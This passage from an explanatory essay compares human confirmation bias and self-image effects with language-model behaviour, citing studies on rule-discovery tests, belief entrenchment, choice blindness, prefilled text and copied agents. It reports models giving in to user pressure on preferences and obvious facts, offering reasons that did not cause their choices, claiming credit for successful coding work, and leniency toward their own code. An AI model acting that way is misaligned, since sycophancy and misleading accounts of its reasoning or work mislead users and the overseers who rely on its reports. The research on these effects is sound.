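| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The instructions raised average rule discovery from 42 to 56 per cent in the six thinking models, which is the paper's headline result. Across all eleven models, the average rose from 32 to 39 per cent, and Dual-Goal made the models without thinking mode do worse. A model that must answer at once may be unable to work out the opposite of its idea.

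Dual-Goal may also work differently in people. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which it greatly improved success even though participants ran fewer negative tests than usual. The participants treated DAX and MED as separate ideas and ran positive tests of each. A set chosen as a likely example of MED counts as a disconfirming test when the count is based on the DAX rule. The models' higher ratio could therefore come from the same habit of positive testing, applied to two rules instead of one.

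### Training the habit in

An instruction has to be in the prompt every time, so the researchers also tried to make the habit permanent. They collected 72,000 tests that models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites and trained models to propose the same tests under the ordinary instruction. The table shows the success of two Qwen3 models, both in thinking mode, before and after training on their own Think-in-Opposites tests.

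| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| New number rules | 21% → 35% | 41% → 64% |
| Blicket test | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, with retries | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| BeyondAIME mathematics, with retries | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

The Blicket test comes from research on children. Some objects, called blickets, turn on a machine when placed on it, following a hidden rule. The model has to work out which objects are blickets and what the rule is. In the mathematics tasks, the model tried a problem and, if its answer was wrong, could try again up to five times.

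The habit transferred unevenly. On the Blicket test, only the larger model clearly improved, and it still scored below the 86 per cent that the original model reached when explicitly told to think of opposites. On mathematics, only the smaller model's gains were statistically significant. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room to improve.

The mathematics result is also only loosely related to confirmation bias, because the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, which a biased reasoner fails to discover. They also didn't compare it with a model trained on the same number of ordinary tests, so any training on long games with feedback might have helped with retries. The number task did include that comparison. The share of rules the small model found rose from 21 per cent to 44 per cent after training on the larger model's ordinary tests, and to 59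 per cent after training on its Think-in-Opposites tests instead. So more than half of the gain with Think-in-Opposites came from having a better teacher.

### Counting disconfirming tests

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and answer that the hidden rules in their own study were generally broad, as Wason's was. Many of the rules were broad. In the range they used, from −99 to 100, about 7 in 8 sets contain at least one odd number. But other rules were narrow. Only about 1 set in 500 consists entirely of primes, and about 1 in 11,000 entirely of cubes. If a model's first guess at a narrow rule is too broad, the model needs positive tests to correct that guess.

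The results differ by type of rule in the way the objection would predict. For thinking models, Dual-Goal raised average success on rules about positive and negative signs, which are fairly broad, from 14 to 72 per cent. On rules about number properties, which include the primes and cubes, it lowered success from 65 to 57 per cent. (The breakdown by type doesn't quite add up to the overall success rates, so small differences in it mean little.)

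A higher ratio also didn't reliably raise the success rate. In another experiment, the researchers gave three thinking models a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, to about 2, but one model's success rate stayed at 79 per cent and the other's rose only from 77 to 79. The researchers think this version was too easy to reveal a difference, though the models still failed in about a fifth of the games.

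The study therefore answers the objection only in part. It shows that models prefer positive tests and that an instruction to do otherwise often helps when the hidden rule is broad. It doesn't show that models avoid evidence against their ideas, because the ratio counts how many tests conflict with a guess, not how much each test could reveal. The experiment with listed rules would allow a better measure, because the candidate rules and their probabilities are known. Researchers could calculate how many bits of information each test offered and compare that with the best test available. A model that keeps choosing tests worth close to zero bits is wasting them, whether they are positive or negative.

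### Reading the results

Even a well-chosen test does little good if the reasoner explains away the result. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied this with 48 Stanford students, half firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both.

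On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Supporters also reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points less, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two sides further apart.

The biased ratings have replicated more consistently than the polarisation. When Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people, the gaps in ratings were 3.2 and 2.8 points, and both sides again said that they had moved apart. But Lord and his colleagues had measured polarisation by asking people how much their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured attitudes before and after has found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found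 substantial bias in how people judged essays, and polarisation in the changes they reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation is real but infrequent.

The original experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side. Both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence.

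People can rate a study as poor and still learn from it, and Bayes' rule shows that this may be reasonable. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and believes that half of all studies are sound and always right, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. If a study finds no deterrence, the probability that it is sound is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17

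compared with 0.64 for a study that finds deterrence. This person should think much less of the contrary study, but it should still lower their confidence in deterrence from 90 to 75 per cent. Reading one study of each kind should leave them at 90, where they started. So a harsher rating for unwelcome evidence doesn't prove bias, but growing more confident after evenly mixed evidence would.

Unequal scrutiny is harder to defend. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Most arguments have some weakness, so a person who searches only one side for flaws will find them only on that side, even if every criticism is fair. A coding agent would show the same bias if it checked for a faulty test after every failure but accepted every pass without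 checking.

### Confidence that drifts during reasoning

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a model has read the evidence fairly, because sometimes the evidence does support its first view. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pattern across many cases. It relies on the martingale property of Bayesian reasoning, under which a reasoner's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs it might hold later. If someone could predict that new evidence would make them more confident, they should be more confident already.

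For example, suppose someone is 70 per cent sure that it will rain and is about to read a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. There is a 62 per cent chance that the forecast will say rain, which would raise their belief to about 0.90, and a 38 per cent chance that it won't, which would lower it to about 0.37. The average is

0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70

so nobody could predict the direction of the change from the starting belief.

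To test models, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read their reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, the belief it expressed at each step. They then fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

where M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average move upward by 0.04 more than a belief that starts at 0.4. They call a positive score *belief entrenchment*, because high beliefs then tend to rise relative to low ones.

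The researchers tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. They also varied the instructions. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. These figures are per step, so the drift can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

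A positive score can have causes other than biased reasoning. A model may state the same view cautiously at first and more firmly at the end, and GPT-4o's ratings would record that as a change in belief. Or the first belief may have been too weak, in which case moving further in the same direction would be right. The forecasting results count against this second explanation, because combinations of model and instruction with scores further from zero tended to produce less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues found no such link for decisions on papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

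Random errors in the ratings could also hide some entrenchment. If GPT-4o happens to rate a starting belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like a move in the opposite direction. These errors push the score down, so the true drift may be larger than reported.

Telling models to think critically and challenge their first view hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none, a difference well within the margin of error. Think-in-Opposites may have worked better in the number task because it gives a specific next step, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides looks more promising for forecasts, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero, though these scores were also less precise. In debates about papers, 11 of the 18 scores were significantly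 positive.

He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which now include most of the strongest systems. One of their six models, DeepSeek R1, was trained this way. Its scores for opinions were about half the average, but still positive when it reasoned alone.

Other researchers have looked for confirmation bias in chains of thought and in security reviews of code. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that most such studies give a model a claim and examine how it argues or answers, rather than which evidence it seeks. An agent has to seek evidence as well as answer, and one that interprets results fairly could still go wrong by running only tests it expects to pass.

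### A bias that needs no stake

People show confirmation bias even when they have nothing to defend. Wason's students had no reason to care whether the rule was "increasing by two", a guess they had made only minutes earlier. Nickerson distinguishes this unmotivated form from the motivated form, in which people protect a belief that matters to them, and considers both well documented.

The unmotivated form can come from thinking about only one idea at a time. Whether a result supports an idea depends on a ratio:

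P(result | the idea is true) / P(result | the idea is false)

Nickerson describes evidence that people often consider only the top half of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if their hypothesis is true. A yes to 8-10-12 is certain if the rule is "rises by two", so it feels like strong support. But it is just as certain if the rule is "any rising numbers", so the ratio between those two rules is 1 and the answer supports neither over the other. A system can make this mistake just by leaving out the alternatives, without the discomfort or threat to self-image that several theories of dissonance require.

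A language model could easily do this. Once it has written that each number is two more than the last, carry-over from context makes numbers that fit this description more likely to come next. To propose 1-2-3, it has to bring in a rule that may not appear anywhere in the text. This would explain why an instruction that puts the opposite into the context can help. It also makes confirmation bias a better candidate than dissonance for carrying over from people to models, since the human process may not require anything that a model lacks. As with the other biases, though, matching behaviour alone can't establish that the bias has carried over.

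The motivated form of confirmation bias is less likely to carry over to language models. People show more bias when the evidence bears on a dispute in which they have a personal stake. The models' higher scores on contested opinions look similar, but the evidence on those questions is also less decisive, so a first impression can persist more easily. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the evidence fixed and vary only whether the model is told that the belief is important to it.

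The number task could also show whether it matters whose guess the model is testing. Jhaveri and colleagues always had a model test its own guess. If the user supplied the guess instead and the model still ran mostly positive tests, then having a guess in the context would be enough to produce this bias towards positive tests. If the model ran more disconfirming tests on the user's guess than on an identical guess of its own, it would also be favouring a guess because it was its own.

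## Where the comparison fails without a lasting self-image

When people favour an idea because it is their own, they may be protecting a picture of themselves as sensible, honest or competent. A language model seems to have no such picture to protect. This suggests a general argument against explaining its behaviour by human consistency biases:

1. People bring their views into line with their actions to protect a lasting self-image.
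2. To do this, they need memories of what they did in other situations, bad feelings when something threatens the self-image, and a reputation to lose.
3. A model has none of these outside its context.
4. The human cause is therefore absent from models.

The conclusion concerns only the cause, not the behaviour or the process behind it.

### What a self-image requires

Psychologists disagree about whether people are protecting a self-image. Aronson and Steele thought they were, but Festinger's original theory requires only two inconsistent thoughts, and Bem's requires no threat. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence that people's ideas about themselves matter. In its version of the rating experiments, quotations promoting either consistency or inconsistency altered how much making a choice changed people's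 ratings. But people may have just followed the quotations' advice, which wouldn't require a threatened self-image.

The claim about memory has better support. In 2001, Lieberman and colleagues reported that people with severe amnesia came to prefer items they had forgotten choosing. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, tested 12 patients with a milder memory disorder and added the control needed to address Chen and Risen's criticism, a set of items that people rate twice before choosing. The patients' ratings of forgotten items spread apart after they chose, but no further than in the control set. In both patients and healthy people, choosing changed the ratings only of items they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting.

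Because the memory test came at the end, people who had come to like the chosen item more could have guessed correctly that they had chosen it, without remembering the choice. To reduce this problem, Chammat and colleagues counted a choice as remembered only if the person was right about both items in the pair. They also scanned the brains of 20 healthy volunteers. During the second rating, the left hippocampus, a region involved in memory, was more active for remembered items that people had already chosen between.

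However, the memory doesn't have to be true. In Henkel and Mather's experiment, people who accepted a false reminder favoured the option they wrongly believed they had chosen. People need a belief about what they did, and text can give a model something comparable. Chammat and colleagues also doubt the implication of Festinger's theory that discomfort starts right after a choice. They think preferences change only when people rate the items again and recall what they chose, which is closer to Bem's account.

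Feelings and reputation look less essential to these effects. Discomfort did not explain the change of attitude in the 2024 replication, and the students in Mather's study showed choice-supportive bias even though their choices were imaginary and no reputation was at stake. Since people can show some of these effects without either, lacking both wouldn't be enough to set a model apart from people.

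### The guessing game

A simple game shows how little a model carries forward apart from text. A user asks it to secretly choose one of ten numbered items and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks which item it chose, and the model answers 7. A person who gave that answer would normally be reporting a choice they had made and remembered.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why a model's answer need not reflect an earlier choice. With fixed weights, the model's internal state depends only on the text so far. Every run that has just reached "DONE" contains the same text and is therefore in the same state. If the user then asks for the item, and one run answers 7 and another answers 3, the first run's state could not already have stood for 7, because the second run was in the same state. The difference arises only when the software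 draws the answer at random. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice.

A model could still have made the same hidden choice in every run, but then it should put nearly all its probability on that item when asked. Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their answers ranged across the ten items.

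The results were very different when the context contained a choice. After the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that item about 99.9 per cent probability. Both models were also right in all 160 cases when asked for the item instead of its number. When Shkolnikov let a model draw an item at random and left the result in the context, the model's later answers matched the draw in about 99 per cent of cases. Its explanations also changed to fit whichever item it had drawn, so a model can give a reason that did not cause its choice.

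Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had earlier interpreted similar results as a sign of unstable belief. They had one model secretly pick a number from a list of ten and answer another model's yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers opened a side branch of the conversation and asked for the target. GPT-4o named a different target in 43 per cent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in every turn. The rates fell to 23 and 12 per cent when the list contained named entities instead of numbers. Models kept to their target only when the researchers gave it in the context.

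Random sampling can't explain GPT-4o's changes, because the researchers set it to always give its most probable answer. But every new question alters the text the model responds to, which can change the probabilities. With invented numbers, item 3 might have a probability of 0.22 and item 7 a probability of 0.20, until the next question changes these to 0.20 and 0.21. The model's answer would then switch from 3 to 7 after a shift far too small to count as a change of mind. Luo and colleagues did measure which item the model favours at each moment, but Shkolnikov's interpretation is better, since a belief about an earlier choice can't drift if there was no choice.

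GPT-4o never contradicted its own yes-or-no answers in these games. It played like someone who starts Twenty Questions without choosing an object and at the end names one that fits all the answers.

Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep its probabilities close to those it gave when first asked. This reduced the share of turns in which it changed its target from 37 to 14 per cent, but every game still contained a contradiction. Training can therefore make a model's preferences steadier without giving it any record of having chosen. A fixed habit of taking the lowest number on the list would make them steadier still, also without such a record.

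### Choice blindness

People can also be wrong about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. For 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent by any measure.

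Participants usually explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are really blind to the swaps. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after swaps whether or not the person objected. Participants also often said afterwards that they had noticed more swaps than they had reported. Those who noticed may have stayed silent because they assumed they had pressed the wrong key or didn't want to accuse the experimenter of a trick. This evidence isn't conclusive, since pupils can react without the person being aware of it, and people who have just learned of a trick may overstate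 how much they noticed. But it suggests that some people who don't object to a swap still remember what they chose.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested both people and models. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies, a kind of judgement companies collect to train models. When Wu presented a rejected reply as the one they had chosen, they failed to report the swap 91 per cent of the time.

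Fifteen models then compared similar pairs and gave reasons for their choices. In the next turn, the user calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model, for example by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time.

Most models seem to have done much better than the people, but their task was easier. The human participants saw only the wrong reply, with no label and nothing to compare it with. The models still had both replies and their own answer in the context, so they only had to refer back to them.

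When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter and no reasons, acceptance of the swaps rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, while six models still detected nearly every swap. Wu concludes that some models only compare the user's statement with the reasons they wrote earlier. But the letter alone was enough for DeepSeek-R1 to detect that the statement was false. It may have treated the bare letter as a slip that the user was correcting.

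Wu also tested open pressure. The user described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. (Wu left out two models because a coding error had altered their prompts.) So models that reliably corrected a false record of their preference gave up the preference itself when someone disagreed, much as models gave too much weight to opposing advice in the experiments on earlier answers.

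Many of these choices were probably close, since Wu's human participants agreed with the existing labels for such pairs only 56 per cent of the time. One might expect someone protecting a self-image to hold out longer, but even a proud person may give way easily on a close choice.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a subtler kind of ownership in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically called the answer an accident.

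Lindsey then repeated the test but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the network's activity before the forced word. The model now tended to accept the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, did not have this effect. So the model seems to check its earlier internal activity, which includes a prediction of what it was about to say.

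This resembles remembering an intention, which is part of what a model lacks according to the argument. But the intention is available only within the context, and the check can't detect a convincing forgery, because the same text produces the same internal values whoever wrote it. The model can detect that "bread" was an unlikely answer, but it would have no grounds for disowning a word it might well have produced.

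The ability is also unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an added pattern only about 20 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models can detect that something is odd but can't reliably identify it, and tend to name common, concrete things instead.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted longer passages. They found questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as independent video games over blockbusters, and placed an argument for the opposite preference in the model's own turn. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these passages as not its own, depending on where the researchers had put them, and it never mistook its own text for someone else's.

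The model often went back to its usual preference without identifying the passage as foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model called a passage foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it went back. The model's consistency in these cases therefore came less from a record of what it had written than from a stable preference from training.

Wang and colleagues also showed models the records of coding tasks and asked whether they had written the assistant's turns. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failures, much as people tend to take credit for success. But a model could do this without any vanity. Suppose that half the records are its own, that it succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks and that the other authors succeed at 40 per cent. The probability that a successful record is its own is then

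(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

compared with 0.25 for a failed one. Claude Opus 4.6, on the other hand, disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes, which would be a strange way to protect a self-image. Some answers also depended on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and they changed when the researchers removed the tags.

### Giving way on obvious facts

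People often defend beliefs that are central to their identity even when they can't answer an objection. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models do the same. It used five well-established facts: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user argued against each fact for 20 turns without offering evidence about it. Some turns appealed to friendship and trust, while others argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything.

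Each of the eight models available in October 2025 gave in at least once, usually within three to eight turns, by either endorsing the false claim or declining to judge it. Eight successors from February 2026 held out longer and better resisted appeals to friendship, but they also gave in at least once. They typically conceded that their confidence came only from training data, then treated this as a reason to doubt the fact.

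A stubborn person could have said, "I can't answer your argument, but two and two still make four." The models that gave in behaved as though they had to drop any claim they could no longer defend.

The researchers did not put any people through the same 20 turns, so we don't know how many would have held out. They also counted a model as giving way if it did so in any one of five runs. A model with a 10 per cent chance of giving way in each run would meet this standard with probability

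1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

so the study shows that users can talk models out of obvious facts but not how often this happens.

These facts also have little to do with most people's self-image. In a more relevant test, the user would challenge both a trait that training has made part of the Assistant's character, such as its honesty, and an equally certain fact unrelated to that character. A model with anything like a self-image to protect should defend its honesty more firmly than the unrelated fact.

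### Self-descriptions across conversations

If a model had a lasting and accurate self-image, its description of itself in one conversation should match its behaviour in another. According to *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models describe their personality traits stably and coherently, but the descriptions only weakly predict their behaviour. Broad traits also predict specific actions poorly in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked eleven models about attitudes and intentions tied to a specific task, such as how carefully the models meant to play a card game. The researchers measured the behaviour either later in the same conversation or in a separate one.

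| Behaviour | Correlation with self-description, same conversation | Correlation with self-description, separate conversations | Match between the model's behaviour in the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour only while those descriptions were still in the context. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both settings (a correlation of +0.59) but did not behave similarly. For implicit bias, behaviour was extremely stable, but models showed more bias when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid it. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between self-description and behaviour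 across separate conversations.

These correlations measure whether self-description and behaviour change together when the researchers vary settings such as randomness and the system prompt. A model that was equally honest under every setting, and described itself that way, would have a very stable character but no variation to correlate. Weak correlations in the table therefore don't prove that the models lack a stable character. Lack of variation is a less likely explanation for the results of a further experiment, because Kocielnik and colleagues assigned the models 30 different personas, which should have produced real differences in behaviour. The personas made self-descriptions steadier across conversations but didn't bring behaviour into line with them.

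### Character, notes and described identities

The best reply to the argument is that training gives a model a character that doesn't depend on any one context. This is the central idea of the persona selection model, and several results above support it, including the stable preferences of Claude Opus 4.5 and the nearly identical levels of implicit bias in separate conversations.

Training may even give a model some ability to monitor that character. Macar, Yang and colleagues' *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models best notice patterns added to their internal activity when they play the assistant persona, and attributes this mostly to later training rather than the first stage. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also attributes to models with later training the ability to recognise and react to their own text. So it is too strong to say that a model has nothing like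 a self outside its context.

A person's self-image includes both what they are like and what they have done, and in Aronson's theory dissonance arises when the two clash. But a model's trained character doesn't include a record of its actions. Its weights don't change when it praises Putin or searches the wrong file, so nothing an agent did last week can threaten its character today unless some text in its context mentions it.

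In a model, this clash can occur only within a context, when text in the model's own turn conflicts with its training. Aronson would expect someone who can't take back an action to change their opinion. Claude Opus 4.5 instead often returned to its trained preference, while GPT-4o moved toward the essay it had written. The direction may depend on how firmly training has fixed the opinion.

Notes can supply the missing record of an agent's actions. They can list its decisions and promises, and could include what its users think of it, a kind of reputation. If consistency in people depends crucially on remembering what they did, as Chammat and colleagues argue, an agent with good notes has a substitute for that memory. Shkolnikov's models kept to a recorded choice almost perfectly.

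That does not settle whether an agent would protect its record as people protect their self-image. To test this, researchers could ask an agent to summarise two sessions with the same mistakes, one labelled as its own work and the other as a different agent's. An agent protecting a self-image should leave out more of the mistakes labelled as its own.

An identity described in the prompt can also have some of the effects of a self-image while it remains in the model's context. o4-mini funded a failing division when the prompt described it as an executive with two decades invested there, and self-descriptions predicted sycophancy only within the same conversation. However, a model will usually adopt whatever description the prompt gives it, whereas people reject many descriptions of themselves.

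These replies limit the argument but don't refute it. A model can keep the same character from one context to the next, but it can't keep a motive to defend a particular past action unless the new context includes a record of that action. Three cases show how much difference this makes.

### A wiped context, a copied agent and a borrowed diary

If an agent commits to a bad repair and someone then deletes its context and notes, it has nothing left to defend when it starts the task again. Chammat and colleagues found roughly the same thing in people, whose choices changed their preferences only if they remembered choosing.

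The agent might still choose the same bad repair, because the same network is processing the same files. Most of the Matplotlib runs that resumed from a point before the mistaken sentence also failed. An observer who saw only the second attempt could easily mistake the repeated choice for commitment to the first.

After an agent is copied, the record of its past actions no longer belongs to a single history. If an agent promises to finish a report and someone then duplicates its whole context, both copies have the same weights and the same record, so the promise should influence them equally, if it influences them at all. A person's reputation belongs to one continuing individual, so human experience gives no guidance about which copy would lose face by breaking the promise. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a related distinction, arguing that two systems could have the same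 functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

Reviewing code in a fresh context is a partial version of this case, because the reviewer is the same network as the author but has no record of writing the code. Khullar and colleagues found less leniency in fresh contexts, so having the same weights is not enough to produce the leniency. Nobody has tested whether a model would be lenient toward work that the prompt attributes to "another copy of you". When Kumaran and colleagues attributed an answer to a different model of similar size, the model being tested no longer favored it, but a model might treat a copy's answer more like its own.

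The last case is an agent that starts with a diary it did not write, full of first-person entries about its decisions. The evidence suggests that it would often accept the entries as its own. Shkolnikov's models had never chosen index 8, yet they reported it as their choice because the context attributed it to them. An entry that clashed with a strong trained preference would probably have less influence, and one in an unfamiliar style might make the agent suspicious. People can be fooled in the same way, as choice blindness and false reminders show, but a person who reads a forged diary can compare it with other memories of the same week, while the agent can only judge whether the entries sound like something it would do.

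An experimenter could use such diaries to separate the effect of an agent's trained character from the effect of the recorded action. Some diaries would record a decision that fits the agent's usual preferences, and others a decision that doesn't. Half of each kind would be labelled as the agent's own and half as a colleague's. All the agents would then see the same evidence that the decision was wrong. If they defended the decisions that fit their preferences equally under both labels, their training would be enough to explain it. If they also defended the decisions that didn't fit, but only when the diary was labelled as their own, this would suggest that a short record of a past decision is enough to commit an agent to it.
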